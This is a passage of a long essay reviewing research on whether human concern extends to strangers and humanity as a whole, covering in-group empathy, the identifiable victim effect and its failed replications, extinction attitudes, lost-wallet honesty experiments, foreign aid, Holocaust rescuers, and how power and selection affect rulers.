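In *Neural Responses to Ingroup and Outgroup Members' Suffering Predict Individual Differences in Costly Helping*, Hein and colleagues (2010) scanned the brains of male football supporters as they watched a fan of their own team or a rival team receive painful shocks. The supporters could then help him by taking some of the pain themselves. Activity in the anterior insula, an area that also responds to a person's own pain, and self-reported empathic concern best predicted whether they would help a fellow supporter. They were least likely to help a rival if they thought badly of him and if watching him suffer produced activity in the nucleus accumbens, an area linked to reward.

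The experiment was small and the same brain area responds to many things, so its activity does not establish that these men enjoyed the rival's pain. The finding about opinions is easier to interpret. If men refused to help mainly because they disliked the rival, their refusal reflected more than a weaker version of the concern they felt for their own side. Some supporters seem to have been indifferent to the rival, and others hostile.

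Who counts as part of one's own group can also change. In *Identity and Emergency Intervention*, Levine and colleagues (2005) had Manchester United supporters write about their team and then walk past a runner who fell and seemed to hurt his ankle. They usually helped if he wore a United shirt. They helped much less often if he wore a plain shirt or the shirt of Liverpool, United's great rival. The rates for those two shirts were about the same, so the supporters seem to have favoured their own group without treating rivals worse than other outsiders. When other United supporters first wrote about being football fans, they helped the man in the Liverpool shirt almost as often as the man in the United shirt. Their group had widened to include rival fans, but they still seldom helped the man in the plain shirt, who remained outside it.

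Most research on empathy measures how much of it a person has. In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) argued that the gap between empathy for insiders and for outsiders matters more. They studied Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' to refugees and Greeks' to Germans. In all three cases, people who felt more empathy for the other group were more willing to help it and less willing to accept passive harm to it, meaning harm through neglect or exclusion rather than attack. Among people with equal empathy for the other group and equal empathic concern in general, those who felt more empathy for their own group were less willing to help the other group and more willing to accept such harm.

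These are correlations, and strong feeling for one's own nation may partly reflect a belief that the other side threatens it. But if the result holds, making people more empathetic could leave outsiders no better off. Someone who comes to feel more for both refugees and the citizens who compete with them for housing may not change their mind about the border. Similarly, Sheri Summers's listeners moved her ahead of the other children on the waiting list without disliking them.

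### When preference becomes harm

Favouring one's own group does not usually mean indifference to others, but it can cause harm even without indifference or ill will. If A, from the earlier table, acted only on the altruism weights (0.8 for family and 0.4 for strangers), A would take 10 units from strangers to give 6 to family, because the family's gain would count for 4.8 and the strangers' loss for 4. Most people, though, seem to have more scruples than this. They treat harming an outsider as worse than failing to help one, and they nearly always help their own group when they can do so without harming others.

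These scruples are least reliable when helping insiders requires harming outsiders, as in the game with only one pool, or when people regard the other group as immoral. People who feel threatened may believe both that their own side can be safe only at the other's expense and that the other side is immoral. A government that wants support for a war has good reason to encourage both beliefs.

People who would not harm outsiders may do little to help those who need it. A family fleeing a war needs someone to let it in, and people who would never attack that family may still vote to keep it out. In the games between rival supporters, the effect of enmity was also to make people withhold help. Whether refusing help counts as harm depends on what people owe to outsiders, but the family is in the same danger even if the voters see their choice as only a preference for their own group.

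## Whether feeling for one person extends to millions

A voter who would help one refugee family at the door may think differently about ten million refugees. The earlier formula adds up the gains to different people, so even a very weak concern for each person becomes enormous in total when there are enough people.

Suppose someone gives every stranger an altruism weight of one-millionth. This person would give up one unit of welfare for a stranger only if the stranger gained more than a million units, which in daily life is practically indifference. But there are about eight billion people, so in a decision that affected everyone equally, the rest of humanity together would count about 8,000 times as much as the person's own welfare. Slight ill will would add up too, so a weight of minus one-millionth would total about −8,000.

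If real concern works this way, the small positive weight that Herd attributes to most people would make them care a great deal about humanity. The table shows what happens if concern grows more slowly than the number of people, or doesn't grow at all. Each figure is the total weight a person puts on a group, where 1 is the weight they put on their own welfare.

| How concern grows | 1 person | 1,000 people | 1 million people | 8 billion people |
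|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 | 8,000 |
| With the square root of the number | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Not at all | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

Three people who fit these descriptions would all treat a single stranger the same way. But the second would value everyone on Earth together less than a tenth as much as themselves, and the third would care no more about all of them than about one. We therefore cannot learn which of the three is most like us from studies of how people treat individuals.

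### Rokia and the statistics

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl in Mali, and promised the money would go to her. Others gave statistics, for example that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

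| Average donation | Statistics | Rokia |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Lesson first | $1.26 | $1.36 |

Psychologists call the gap in the first row the identifiable victim effect. The lesson nearly closed it, but only by making people less generous to Rokia. In another experiment, with 159 people, those who saw only Rokia's story gave an average of $2.38, those who saw only the statistics gave $1.14, and those who saw both gave $1.43. In the last experiment, people who had just solved arithmetic problems gave Rokia much less than those who had described their feelings about words such as "baby". Neither task changed how much people gave in response to the statistics.

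Small and colleagues concluded that thinking analytically weakens sympathy for one victim without creating any for large numbers of victims. If they are right, that is a problem for Bloom, who wants reasoning to replace empathy. However, in the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Feelings predicted donations best among those who read about Rokia without the lesson, but this is only indirect evidence that she moved people more.

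The experiment also tests additive concern less directly than it seems to, because five dollars buys the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or three million are. A donor with perfectly additive concern would consider how many people the money could help, and might reasonably give the same to both appeals. Giving less when more people are in need is harder to justify.

### Does the effect exist?

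Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results from such experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them. Identification therefore explained about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how much people helped. The correlation was 0.10 when the appeal identified a single victim and −0.09 when it identified a group, so identifying a group may even have reduced giving.

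Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalysed the same results and found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish positive findings. After they corrected for this, the estimated correlation was 0.002. They also ran a preregistered replication of two of the Rokia experiments and found no effect. FORRT's replication database lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. However, participants in the replication divided imaginary money, while the original participants gave up real money they had in hand.

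Other studies have also failed to find the effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports in its subtitle a "failure to find a difference" between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, ran five studies with nearly 8,000 people, also using imaginary money. Pictures and personal stories often distressed people more but did not make them more generous. In a study about childhood cancer, people who read a personal letter from a dead child's parents offered an average of $55.51, while those who read a plain description of the hospital's work offered $70.70.

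A single victim sometimes attracts very large donations. In 1987, the public sent over $700,000 after a child known as "Baby Jessica" fell down a well in Texas. Very few children in danger receive anything like this, though most of them also have names and faces. Jessica had constant news coverage and a rescue that everyone could follow, so her case is weak evidence that a name and a photograph are enough to attract such sums.

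### One child, two children, eight

Compassion fade is the reported fall in feeling or giving as the number of people in need rises. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked people in Israel to help pay for medical treatment for either one sick child or eight. The total cost was the same, so each dollar did eight times as much good when there were eight children. Someone whose concern adds up across people should therefore have been more willing to pay for the group. When the children had names and pictures, people gave more to the single child and felt more distress about them.

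In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) tested whether people give less for two children than for one. They showed Swedish students either Rokia or a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or both, and asked how much of 70 crowns they would give. In the first study the money was imaginary, and students offered an average of 37.7 crowns for one child and 26.3 for two. In the second study they had just earned the money, and gave an average of 24.5 crowns for one child and 21.5 for two. The second result is weak because it reaches the usual threshold for significance only in a one-tailed test, which ignores any difference in the opposite direction.

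A third study measured activity in the cheek muscles used for smiling, which were more active when students looked at one child than at two. This is an odd way to measure compassion, which usually involves sorrow for the sufferer. Similarly, students in the first two studies rated how positive they felt about donating. Västfjäll and colleagues may have measured the pleasure of helping more than concern for the children, and this pleasure could fade while concern stays the same.

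The largest summary of this research, a meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues called *Helping one or helping many?*, covers 95 samples and 13,259 people. It supports compassion fade and links it to people's expectations that helping a larger group will feel less good and make less difference. But faults in the original studies also affect the meta-analysis, and the reanalysis by Maier and colleagues shows how much selective publication can exaggerate a closely related effect.

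Later researchers repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 1,835 Americans and found no sign that eight children moved people less than one. Participants said how much of an imaginary five dollars they would give. On average they offered about three dollars, regardless of how many children there were or whether they saw names and pictures. The one clear difference was that they offered less when the children were Russian. The five-dollar limit may have hidden some differences, since many people offered all of it.

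Nothing suggested that eight children moved people more than one child did, either, and this finding has held up best. Moche and colleagues asked people how much they would give toward Christmas presents at a kindergarten with 20 poor children or with 200. Average offers were about $39 and $75, but the amounts varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference was real, ten times as many children attracted less than twice as much money.

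People can give more weight to the number of children in need when something prompts them to think about numbers. Moche and colleagues asked other participants how much they would give to just one child, or to five, before asking about the whole kindergarten. They then offered about $63 for 20 children and $204 for 200. The increase is still far from proportional, and a few very large imaginary gifts probably raised the second average. But the result suggests that people think more children deserve more money, and often fail to apply this belief when they see only one number. *Compassion fade* may also depend on who is donating. In *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, it appeared only among people who were not environmentalists, so a settled commitment to a cause may protect against it.

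The experiments therefore provide little evidence that people reliably care less about many people than about one, but they give good reason to doubt that concern grows in proportion to numbers, as it would have to for a weight of one in a million to add up to 8,000. However, most of the experiments involve only a few dollars and compare concern for hundreds of people at most. Nobody has measured how the average person's concern changes between a million people and a billion.

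### Why larger numbers do not move people more

One explanation is that feeling depends on attention, and people can attend to only a few others at once. This is close to Hume's view that sympathy depends on how vividly we imagine someone. Västfjäll and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less sympathy for a pictured child when other children appeared alongside. They also found that compassion fade reversed when their description made several children seem like a single unit. If attention is the limit, people might feel as strongly for a family or a village as for one person, but nobody could picture eight billion people as a unit without losing sight of them as individuals.

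Another explanation is that people lose interest when their help seems too small to matter. Small and colleagues give the example of an event that kills ten people, which causes great concern in a community of 200 but little in a population of many millions. Similarly, people may give less to save one person when 87 others are also in danger, though the person saved benefits just as much. Västfjäll and colleagues tested this explanation by asking students how likely a donation was to make a real difference. The students thought it slightly less likely with two children than with one, but their feelings about donating, not this difference, explained why they gave less. That analysis relies on correlations between answers given at about the same time, so it cannot show whether the feelings or the decision about how much to give came first.

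Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011) proposed in *Escaping Affect* that people avoid feeling for large groups because they expect the feeling to overwhelm them or cost them money. In their first experiment, participants read about either one child refugee from Darfur or eight, and half of them expected the researchers to ask for a donation afterward. Those who expected the request felt less compassion for eight children than for one, while those who did not felt more for the eight. An inability to feel more for a group would not explain why expecting a request made a difference.

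Two further experiments supported the same conclusion. In one, compassion fell as the number of victims rose, but only among people who were good at controlling their emotions. In the other, it did not fall among participants whom Cameron and Payne told to experience their feelings without trying to suppress them.

This theory might explain some of the failed replications, because imaginary donations give people no reason to protect themselves from feeling. But Västfjäll and colleagues found a larger drop with imaginary money than with real money, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Cameron and Payne's experiments also need larger replications before we can rely on them much.

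People seem to avoid empathy even when nobody asks them for anything. In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) repeatedly let participants choose between two decks of cards with pictures of people. With one deck, they had to describe the person's outward features; with the other, they had to try to feel what the person felt. Participants chose the empathy deck only about a third of the time, mainly, it seems, because they found empathizing tiring and thought they were bad at it. When the researchers told participants they were good at empathizing, the participants stopped avoiding it. The study tested sharing a feeling, so it does not show that people avoid compassion, and a person who avoids both could still send money on principle.

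How far concern could extend depends on which of these explanations is right. If the problem is attention, people will need to rely on the number of people affected when their feelings don't reflect it. If people feel less because their help seems too small, that reason shouldn't apply to someone who could help everyone. But if people avoid feeling in order to avoid sacrifice, they will feel least when helping would require the most sacrifice, however many people they could save.

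### Extinction and future people

All of this concerns people who exist now, but someone who cares about humanity as a continuing whole should also mind if no more people are ever born. To isolate this concern, Derek Parfit asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He asked which is worse, the step from peace to the first war or the step from the first war to the second. Parfit thought the second step was much worse, because it would also destroy everything that humanity might have gone on to do.

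In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked members of the public whether the step from no catastrophe to one that kills 80 per cent of people is worse than the step from there to human extinction. Counting only people alive today, the first step is four times as bad, with about 6.4 billion deaths compared with 1.6 billion. Someone who thinks the second step is worse must care about something besides those deaths, such as future generations or the survival of civilisation.

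Most participants thought that extinction would be the worst outcome and that people should prevent it. But when asked the plain question, fewer than a quarter thought the second step, from most people dying to everyone dying, was worse than the first. That proportion rose in other versions of the question. It was a little under half when the victims were zebras, and about the same when the catastrophe left people unharmed but unable to have children. It was about two in five when the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters when they said that surviving humans would go on to build a far better world.

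The zebra results suggest that people understand what it means to lose a species. When the victims are human, people seem to think mainly about the individuals who die. Concern for individuals can therefore distract from concern for humanity over time, though both are forms of caring about humanity. The reminder may have brought out a concern participants already had, or it may only have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The large effect of a better future also suggests that many people value humanity's survival partly for how well future people would live.

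In *How important is the end of humanity?*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues later asked a related question of 2,541 people in the United States and China. Participants thought preventing extinction was a global priority that deserves far more resources, but one important issue among several. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and thought it would have to be around 30 per cent before preventing it became the highest priority. If deaths simply add up, a 5 per cent chance of eight billion deaths is equivalent to 400 million deaths, even before counting anyone not yet born. Few people would call 400 million deaths one issue among several, so participants do not seem to be multiplying the probability by the number of deaths. Arguments for giving extinction more priority hardly changed their minds.

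### Scheffler's last generation

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that surveys of this kind would miss how much future people matter to us. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. His other example comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile, nobody has been born for 25 years, and the people now alive will be the last. Nobody dies early in this case, so sympathy for the victims of a disaster cannot explain our horror.

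Scheffler conjectures that many people would lose their motivation if they knew humanity would soon die out. A cancer researcher whose work might take decades to produce a cure would have little reason to continue. He thinks that activities with no obvious connection to the future, such as writing novels or studying history, would also seem less worthwhile, because we usually think of them as part of a human story that will continue.

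Scheffler compares the prospect of humanity's end with that of our own deaths. We all know that we and everyone we love will die, probably within a century, yet most of us still find our lives worth living. If the absence of later generations would undermine that confidence, then in one respect the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival. Scheffler calls humanity's continued existence after our deaths the collective afterlife, and he thinks our reliance on it reveals a limit to our egoism.

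The conjecture may be wrong about how people would behave. In a reply published with the lectures, Harry Frankfurt argued that music, friendship and relief from pain would keep their value without any future generations. Susan Wolf, another commentator, suggested that the last people might find meaning in looking after one another. It is also unclear why the date of extinction should matter so much, since humanity will presumably die out eventually and hardly anyone gives up a career over that. Scheffler discusses the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding. We find the boy funny rather than wise. We seem to need humanity to last long after us, but not for ever.

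Even if Scheffler is right about our reactions, it does not follow that we care about the people who come after us. The cancer researcher may need later scientists to finish a project, just as Batson's executive needed bicycle paths to look good. The researcher wants them only to exist and continue the work, and they could do both while miserable.

Scheffler could reply that most projects of this kind already include concern for others. People usually study cancer because they want patients to live, so the loss of all future patients would matter to them for the patients' sake. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that love of humanity is itself one of our reasons for wanting it to survive and flourish. This reply is convincing for the researcher, but less so for someone who wants to be remembered. The two may be equally distressed to learn that no more children will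 be born, so we cannot tell from their distress which of them cares about the children.

Dependence on other people also differs from concern for them in how much their numbers matter. A novelist who hopes for readers in the next century needs enough of them to keep the books in print. A hundred million would probably be enough, and billions more would add little. The novelist also doesn't need those readers to be free or well fed, as long as some have time to read.

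## Whether concern survives cost and power

Much of the evidence so far comes from people telling researchers that strangers matter, which they can say without giving anything up, or from choices about a few dollars that participants had just received. Watching people who do not know they are being studied helps show whether concern survives a real temptation to be selfish.

### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

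For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had 17,303 "lost" wallets handed in across 355 cities in 40 countries. A research assistant walked up to the counter of a bank, museum, post office, hotel or public office, claimed to have found a wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and hurried off. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a grocery list, a key and three business cards with a fictitious local man's name and email address. Some also held local money worth $13.45. The researchers recorded whether the employee emailed the owner within 100 days.

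In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, they added wallets containing $94.15. They also asked 299 non-experts and 279 academic economists to guess how many Americans would report each kind of wallet.

| Money in the wallet | Reported, 40 countries | Reported, US, UK and Poland | Non-experts' guess for the US | Economists' guess for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 46% | 73% | 69% |
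| $13.45 | 51% | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | Not tested | 72% | 55% | 66% |

In 38 of the 40 countries, employees reported wallets with money more often than wallets without it. They do not seem to have been afraid of getting caught, since security cameras, the presence of other people and differences in American states' laws on lost property made little difference. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, they got back more than 98 per cent of the money, so employees were not returning the wallets and keeping the cash.

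Altruism alone cannot explain why people were more likely to return wallets that held more money. A finder who keeps $94 gains what the owner loses. If a dollar is worth the same to both and the finder cares less about the owner than about themselves, each extra dollar makes keeping the wallet more tempting. Cohn and colleagues think the increase comes from theft aversion, the wish not to see oneself as a thief. In separate surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held.

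The key is a better test of concern because it is valuable only to its owner. In the same three countries, employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money and a key than one with the same money and no key. Survey respondents did not reliably think that keeping the wallet with the key was more like stealing. So some employees apparently reported the wallet because they cared about the trouble that losing the key would cause its owner.

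In PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets*, Valerie Reyna took this result to mean that people are "surprisingly caring about others". Cohn told the University of Zurich that people care more about seeing themselves as honest than about a short-term gain. His reading explains the effect of money better, and is close to Adam Smith's view that people spare strangers largely for the sake of their own character. Concern for the owner explains the effect of the key. But 60 per cent of employees who received a wallet with a key and no money never wrote to the owner, although doing so would have taken only a few minutes.

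The experiment is also weak evidence about concern for humanity as a whole. The grocery list was in the local language so that the owner would look like a local resident, and the finders were employees at work, who may have thought that dealing with lost property was part of their job.

### Email in China

Average reporting rates ranged from 14 to 76 per cent. According to the Taipei Times (2019), Switzerland and Norway had the highest rates, and Peru, Morocco and China had the lowest. China's low ranking led to a long debate.

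Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and also checked whether they could get the wallets back. According to NetEase's *中国人诚信度排名垫底?*, a Chinese press account, employees emailed only 27.4 per cent of the owners, but the researchers recovered 77.8 per cent of the wallets. Yang and colleagues argued that people in collectivist cultures tend to show honesty by keeping a lost wallet safe, and reported that recovery was more common in more collectivist Chinese provinces.

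Three members of the original team found an error in that last result. Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn's *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"* shows that the supposed effect of collectivism changes from positive to negative depending on which city the analysis uses as its baseline. In *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with them about the error. The three researchers also found that among recovered wallets that had contained money, some of it was missing in 13 per cent of cases where the employee had not emailed and 5 per cent where the employee had, a difference that could be due to chance.

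The complaint about email is still valid. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty*, let finders in Beijing and Shanghai contact the owner through WeChat, a messaging app that most Chinese people use daily. The reporting rate for wallets without money was 59.3 per cent. In the original study the Chinese rate for such wallets was 7 per cent, though Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly because the designs differed. They also found in online experiments that people suspected a scam, especially when the wallet was empty. A low rate may therefore partly reflect how people communicate and what they fear, so the ranking of countries is a poor measure of how much their citizens care. Comparing wallets with and without money within one country avoids most of these problems, and the Chinese replication found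 the same effect of money on emails.

The World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* concludes from global data on lost wallets that people are too pessimistic about how kind their communities are. The American guesses were too pessimistic for wallets with a lot of money, but for empty wallets they were well above the combined rate in the three countries. People may therefore overestimate how much trouble others will take out of kindness alone.

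### Voting to give money away

Returning a lost wallet costs the finder at most the money inside, but reducing world poverty would require people in rich countries to pay year after year. Surveys suggest that many are willing. For *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries and another 8,000 in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. They asked about a worldwide price on carbon emissions that would fund an equal cash transfer to everyone. Since rich people emit much more than poor people, most Europeans and Americans would pay more than they received. Three-quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported the scheme, even when they understood what it would cost them.

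Respondents may have said they supported the scheme to look good. An earlier version, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch's *International Attitudes Toward Global Policies* (2023), describes several tests for this. In one, respondents saw a list of policies and said only how many they supported. Some lists included the scheme and some did not, so the researchers could estimate support for it without anyone revealing an opinion on it. They found no sign that people had exaggerated their support. Majorities were also willing to sign a real petition for the scheme. When respondents chose between two imaginary political programmes, they were more likely to choose a programme if it included the scheme.

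These tests are good evidence that people meant what they said, but weaker evidence that they would pay, because signing a petition is free and one signature is very unlikely to bring about a worldwide tax. The tax would also make everyone else pay, so someone can sincerely support it and never send money abroad alone, just as people who support a higher income tax seldom send the treasury extra money.

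People can support international redistribution without making it a priority. According to *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, which sets out the plan for a later study, respondents who divided a budget gave global issues a substantial share, but less than most national ones. A politician could therefore ignore the majority's support for redistribution without losing many votes, if most of these voters care more about national issues such as hospitals. The later study, *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025), observes that policymakers hardly ever propose such redistribution.

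*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) reports an early 2026 survey by Banerjee and colleagues that did ask about paying alone. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, 73.5 per cent of respondents supported giving 0.5 per cent of national income to poor countries, and 59.5 per cent said they would donate 0.5 per cent of their own income. If that 59.5 per cent had average incomes and donated as they said, they would give about 0.3 per cent of all personal income, far more than actual private giving to poor countries.

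### What governments give

Governments give less than the survey respondents say they want. Official aid from the OECD's main group of donors was $174.3 billion in 2025, according to preliminary figures from the OECD (2026). That was 0.26 per cent of their combined national income, down from 0.34 per cent the year before and well below the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent. Adjusted for inflation, aid fell by 23.1 per cent, the largest annual drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent, to 0.09 per cent of its national income, according to DW (2026). Eurodad, a network of European campaign groups, says the OECD expects a further fall of 5.8 per cent in 2026.

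The fall in foreign aid in 2025 does not show that people in rich countries don't mean what they tell researchers. Malay Mail (2026) reports that the United States alone accounted for three-quarters of the fall, and it's hard to believe that Americans became less than half as concerned about foreigners within a year. Their government changed, and aid budgets depend on which party wins elections that are mostly decided by other issues.

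Voters may also not know how much their government gives in foreign aid. KFF, an American health policy organisation, has repeatedly found that Americans on average think aid is about a quarter of the federal budget, when it is actually around 1 per cent. Someone who believes it is a quarter and wants it cut to 10 per cent is unknowingly asking for a large increase.

Aid does not always express concern. Eurodad complains that donors have used it for strategic and commercial ends, and official figures include some of what governments spend on refugees at home. Changes in aid, including the fall, therefore do not prove that citizens care more or less. Still, foreigners cannot rely much on the sympathy that surveys detect, since nearly three-quarters of respondents can favour giving 0.5 per cent while their governments give about half of that.

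### Hiding Jews from the Nazis

In much of occupied Europe, people who hid Jews during the Holocaust risked prison, deportation or death. The American philosopher Richard Rorty asked why they did it in *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989). In a passage that *If you were a Jew* quotes, he guessed that Danes and Italians would usually have explained themselves in "parochial terms", saying that this particular Jew was a fellow Milanese or a fellow Jutlander, belonged to the same union, or also had small children. He thought Belgians less often saw Jews in such ways. He argued more broadly that "because she is a human being" is a weak reason for risking one's life, and that people feel most solidarity with a group smaller than the human race.

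The British political theorist Norman Geras checked this guess against rescuers' own accounts. In *Richard Rorty and the Righteous Among the Nations* (1995), he grants that researchers disagree about much else, but says their findings all contradict Rorty on this point. Many rescuers said they had acted because of how human beings ought to be treated.

The largest study he could draw on was *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), by Samuel and Pearl Oliner. It is based on interviews with 406 rescuers, 126 non-rescuers of similar age, sex and education who had lived in the same countries, and 150 survivors. About nine in ten rescuers had helped at least one stranger, and more than half had known none of the people they helped before the war. This is evidence against the idea that rescuers mainly saved their neighbours, but weaker evidence against the idea that they saved fellow citizens, because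 a stranger can be a fellow Milanese.

The Oliners also classified what had first led each rescuer to help. Thirty-seven per cent acted out of feeling for someone in distress, 11 per cent acted on a principle such as justice, and 52 per cent responded to the expectations of a group or authority they respected, such as a church or a resistance network. This majority fits neither Rorty's view nor Geras's very well. A Dutch Calvinist who hid strangers because his pastor asked him to was acting out of loyalty to his congregation, but the people he hid were outside it.

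For *The Heart of Altruism* (1996), Kristen Monroe held long interviews with small groups of philanthropists, rescuers and people who had won medals for saving a life, and with entrepreneurs for comparison. She concluded that background, religion and expected rewards did not explain the differences between the groups, and that the altruists shared a view of themselves as bound to all humanity. The entrepreneurs had never faced the rescuers' choice, so comparing the two groups can't show who would help when faced with it.

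All these interviews took place decades after the war. By then many of the rescuers had received public honours, and the language of human rights had become common. A woman who opened her door in 1942 because a frightened child was standing there might sincerely explain in 1985 that all human beings are equal. Geras's evidence depends heavily on such explanations, though Rorty offered no testimony for his own view.

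The Oliners' interviews are also likely to miss rescuers with mixed motives, because most of the rescuers they studied had been recognised by Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority, which does not honour people who helped for payment. Yad Vashem's *The German Righteous Among the Nations* acknowledges that its criteria leave out many less committed helpers. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the Oliners' data in *The Importance of Being Asked* (2000) and found that people were far more likely to help when someone asked them directly. Some of those who did nothing may have differed from the rescuers mainly in that nobody asked them for help.

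Death rates provide a check that does not rely on memory. The Germans and their helpers killed about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands and fewer than half of those in Belgium. Yet most Jews in the Netherlands were Dutch citizens, and many were well integrated, while more than nine in ten Jews in Belgium were foreigners. If fellowship with compatriots mattered most, Jews should have been safer in the Netherlands. The comparison does not refute Rorty, because the German administration, the local police and the chances of escape also differed between the two countries, but it makes his contrast with Belgium poor evidence.

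There were few rescuers, whatever moved them. When that volume appeared, Yad Vashem had honoured 17,433 people, of whom 336 were German. The true number of helpers was certainly higher, but even a hundred times as many would be evidence only that people can care about strangers at enormous risk to themselves, not that most people would.

### Whether power reduces empathy

Rescuers had little power and a lot to lose. A ruler could usually help millions of people without personal risk, but several psychologists have argued that power itself makes people less attentive to others.

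Adam Galinsky and colleagues tested whether power makes people less likely to take others' perspectives in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006). They asked some participants to recall having power over someone, and others to recall someone having power over them. Each participant then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Of those who had recalled having power, 33 per cent drew an E that looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The result was often used to illustrate how power corrupts. But Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated one of the paper's experiments with more than 3,000 participants for *Many Labs 3* (2016) and found no effect of power on perspective-taking.

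People who fail to take someone's perspective may still feel compassion. Gerben van Kleef and colleagues (2008) studied compassion more directly in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, in which 118 students talked in pairs about times when they had suffered. Students who generally felt more powerful reported less compassion as they listened. Since the researchers did not give anyone power, callousness may have made these students feel powerful, rather than the reverse.

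Power may instead bring out differences that already exist between people. Serena Chen and colleagues (2001) sat students in a professor's chair or in the visitor's chair opposite, then let them choose tasks and leave the rest for someone else. In the professor's chair, students who valued looking after others took on more of the long tasks, while those who thought of relationships as exchanges of favours took on fewer. The experiment was small, and sitting in the professor's chair gave students no real authority.

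The strongest evidence comes from games with real money. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues appointed some participants as leaders, who decided their own and their followers' earnings. Leaders could choose options that paid them more but reduced the group's total. Among 478 participants, leaders chose such options more often when they had more followers and when they had more options. In a second study, people who had scored high on a measure of honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on.

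This does not show that power reduced anyone's concern, because leaders with more followers and more options could also gain more by cheating. Someone with the same modest α might have behaved well with less power and badly with more. The followers were equally badly off under either explanation. Whether or not power reduces empathy, a person who treats others well as an ordinary citizen may treat them badly as a ruler.

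### Who ends up in charge

Rulers also differ from other people before they come to power. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits often rise to power, and that dictators with such traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. Such people tend to want power more than others do, and they will lie, betray allies or kill to get it. Althaus and Baumann worry that such a person could do even more damage with advanced technology, including AI.

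If this is right, a small minority can matter a great deal. Suppose 1 in 100 people has these traits. If chance alone picked rulers, 1 in 100 rulers would have them, and a country with twenty successive rulers would have an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one with them. If people with these traits are ten times as likely as others to become rulers, about 9 in 100 rulers will have them, and the chance that at least one of the twenty has them rises to 85 per cent, even though the average citizen's concern is the same.

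The factor of ten is only an illustration, and the evidence for a large factor is thin. Nobody gave Stalin or Mao a psychological assessment, so diagnoses of dictators depend on their conduct in office, which is also what the diagnoses are meant to explain. Evidence from ordinary organisations suggests a much smaller effect. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.07 between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. If both followed a bell curve, someone in the most psychopathic 1 per cent would be a little over twice as likely as the average person to reach a one-in-a-million position.

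Althaus and Baumann could reply that an office manager and a dictator reach their positions in very different ways. A company can dismiss a manager who threatens colleagues, but in a civil war or a purge, people who hesitate to kill their rivals are often killed themselves. Ruthlessness probably helps most where there are fewest rules about how to gain power, which is also where a ruler can do the most harm.

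### What institutions change

Leopold II was constitutional king of the Belgians and, from 1885 to 1908, absolute ruler of the Congo Free State. cousin_it cites him to show that a ruler's goodwill may stop at his own people. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, attributes the difference between his rule in Belgium and in the Congo to the number of people whose support he needed. In Belgium he had to work with ministers and a parliament who answered to voters. In the Congo he needed only a small force of officers and agents, whom he could pay from what they extracted.

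Both explanations fit Leopold, because the people he favoured could also restrain him. Other cases help tell the two explanations apart. Stalin and Pol Pot killed enormous numbers of their own citizens, so belonging to the ruler's country is not much protection when the ruler does not need its people's consent.

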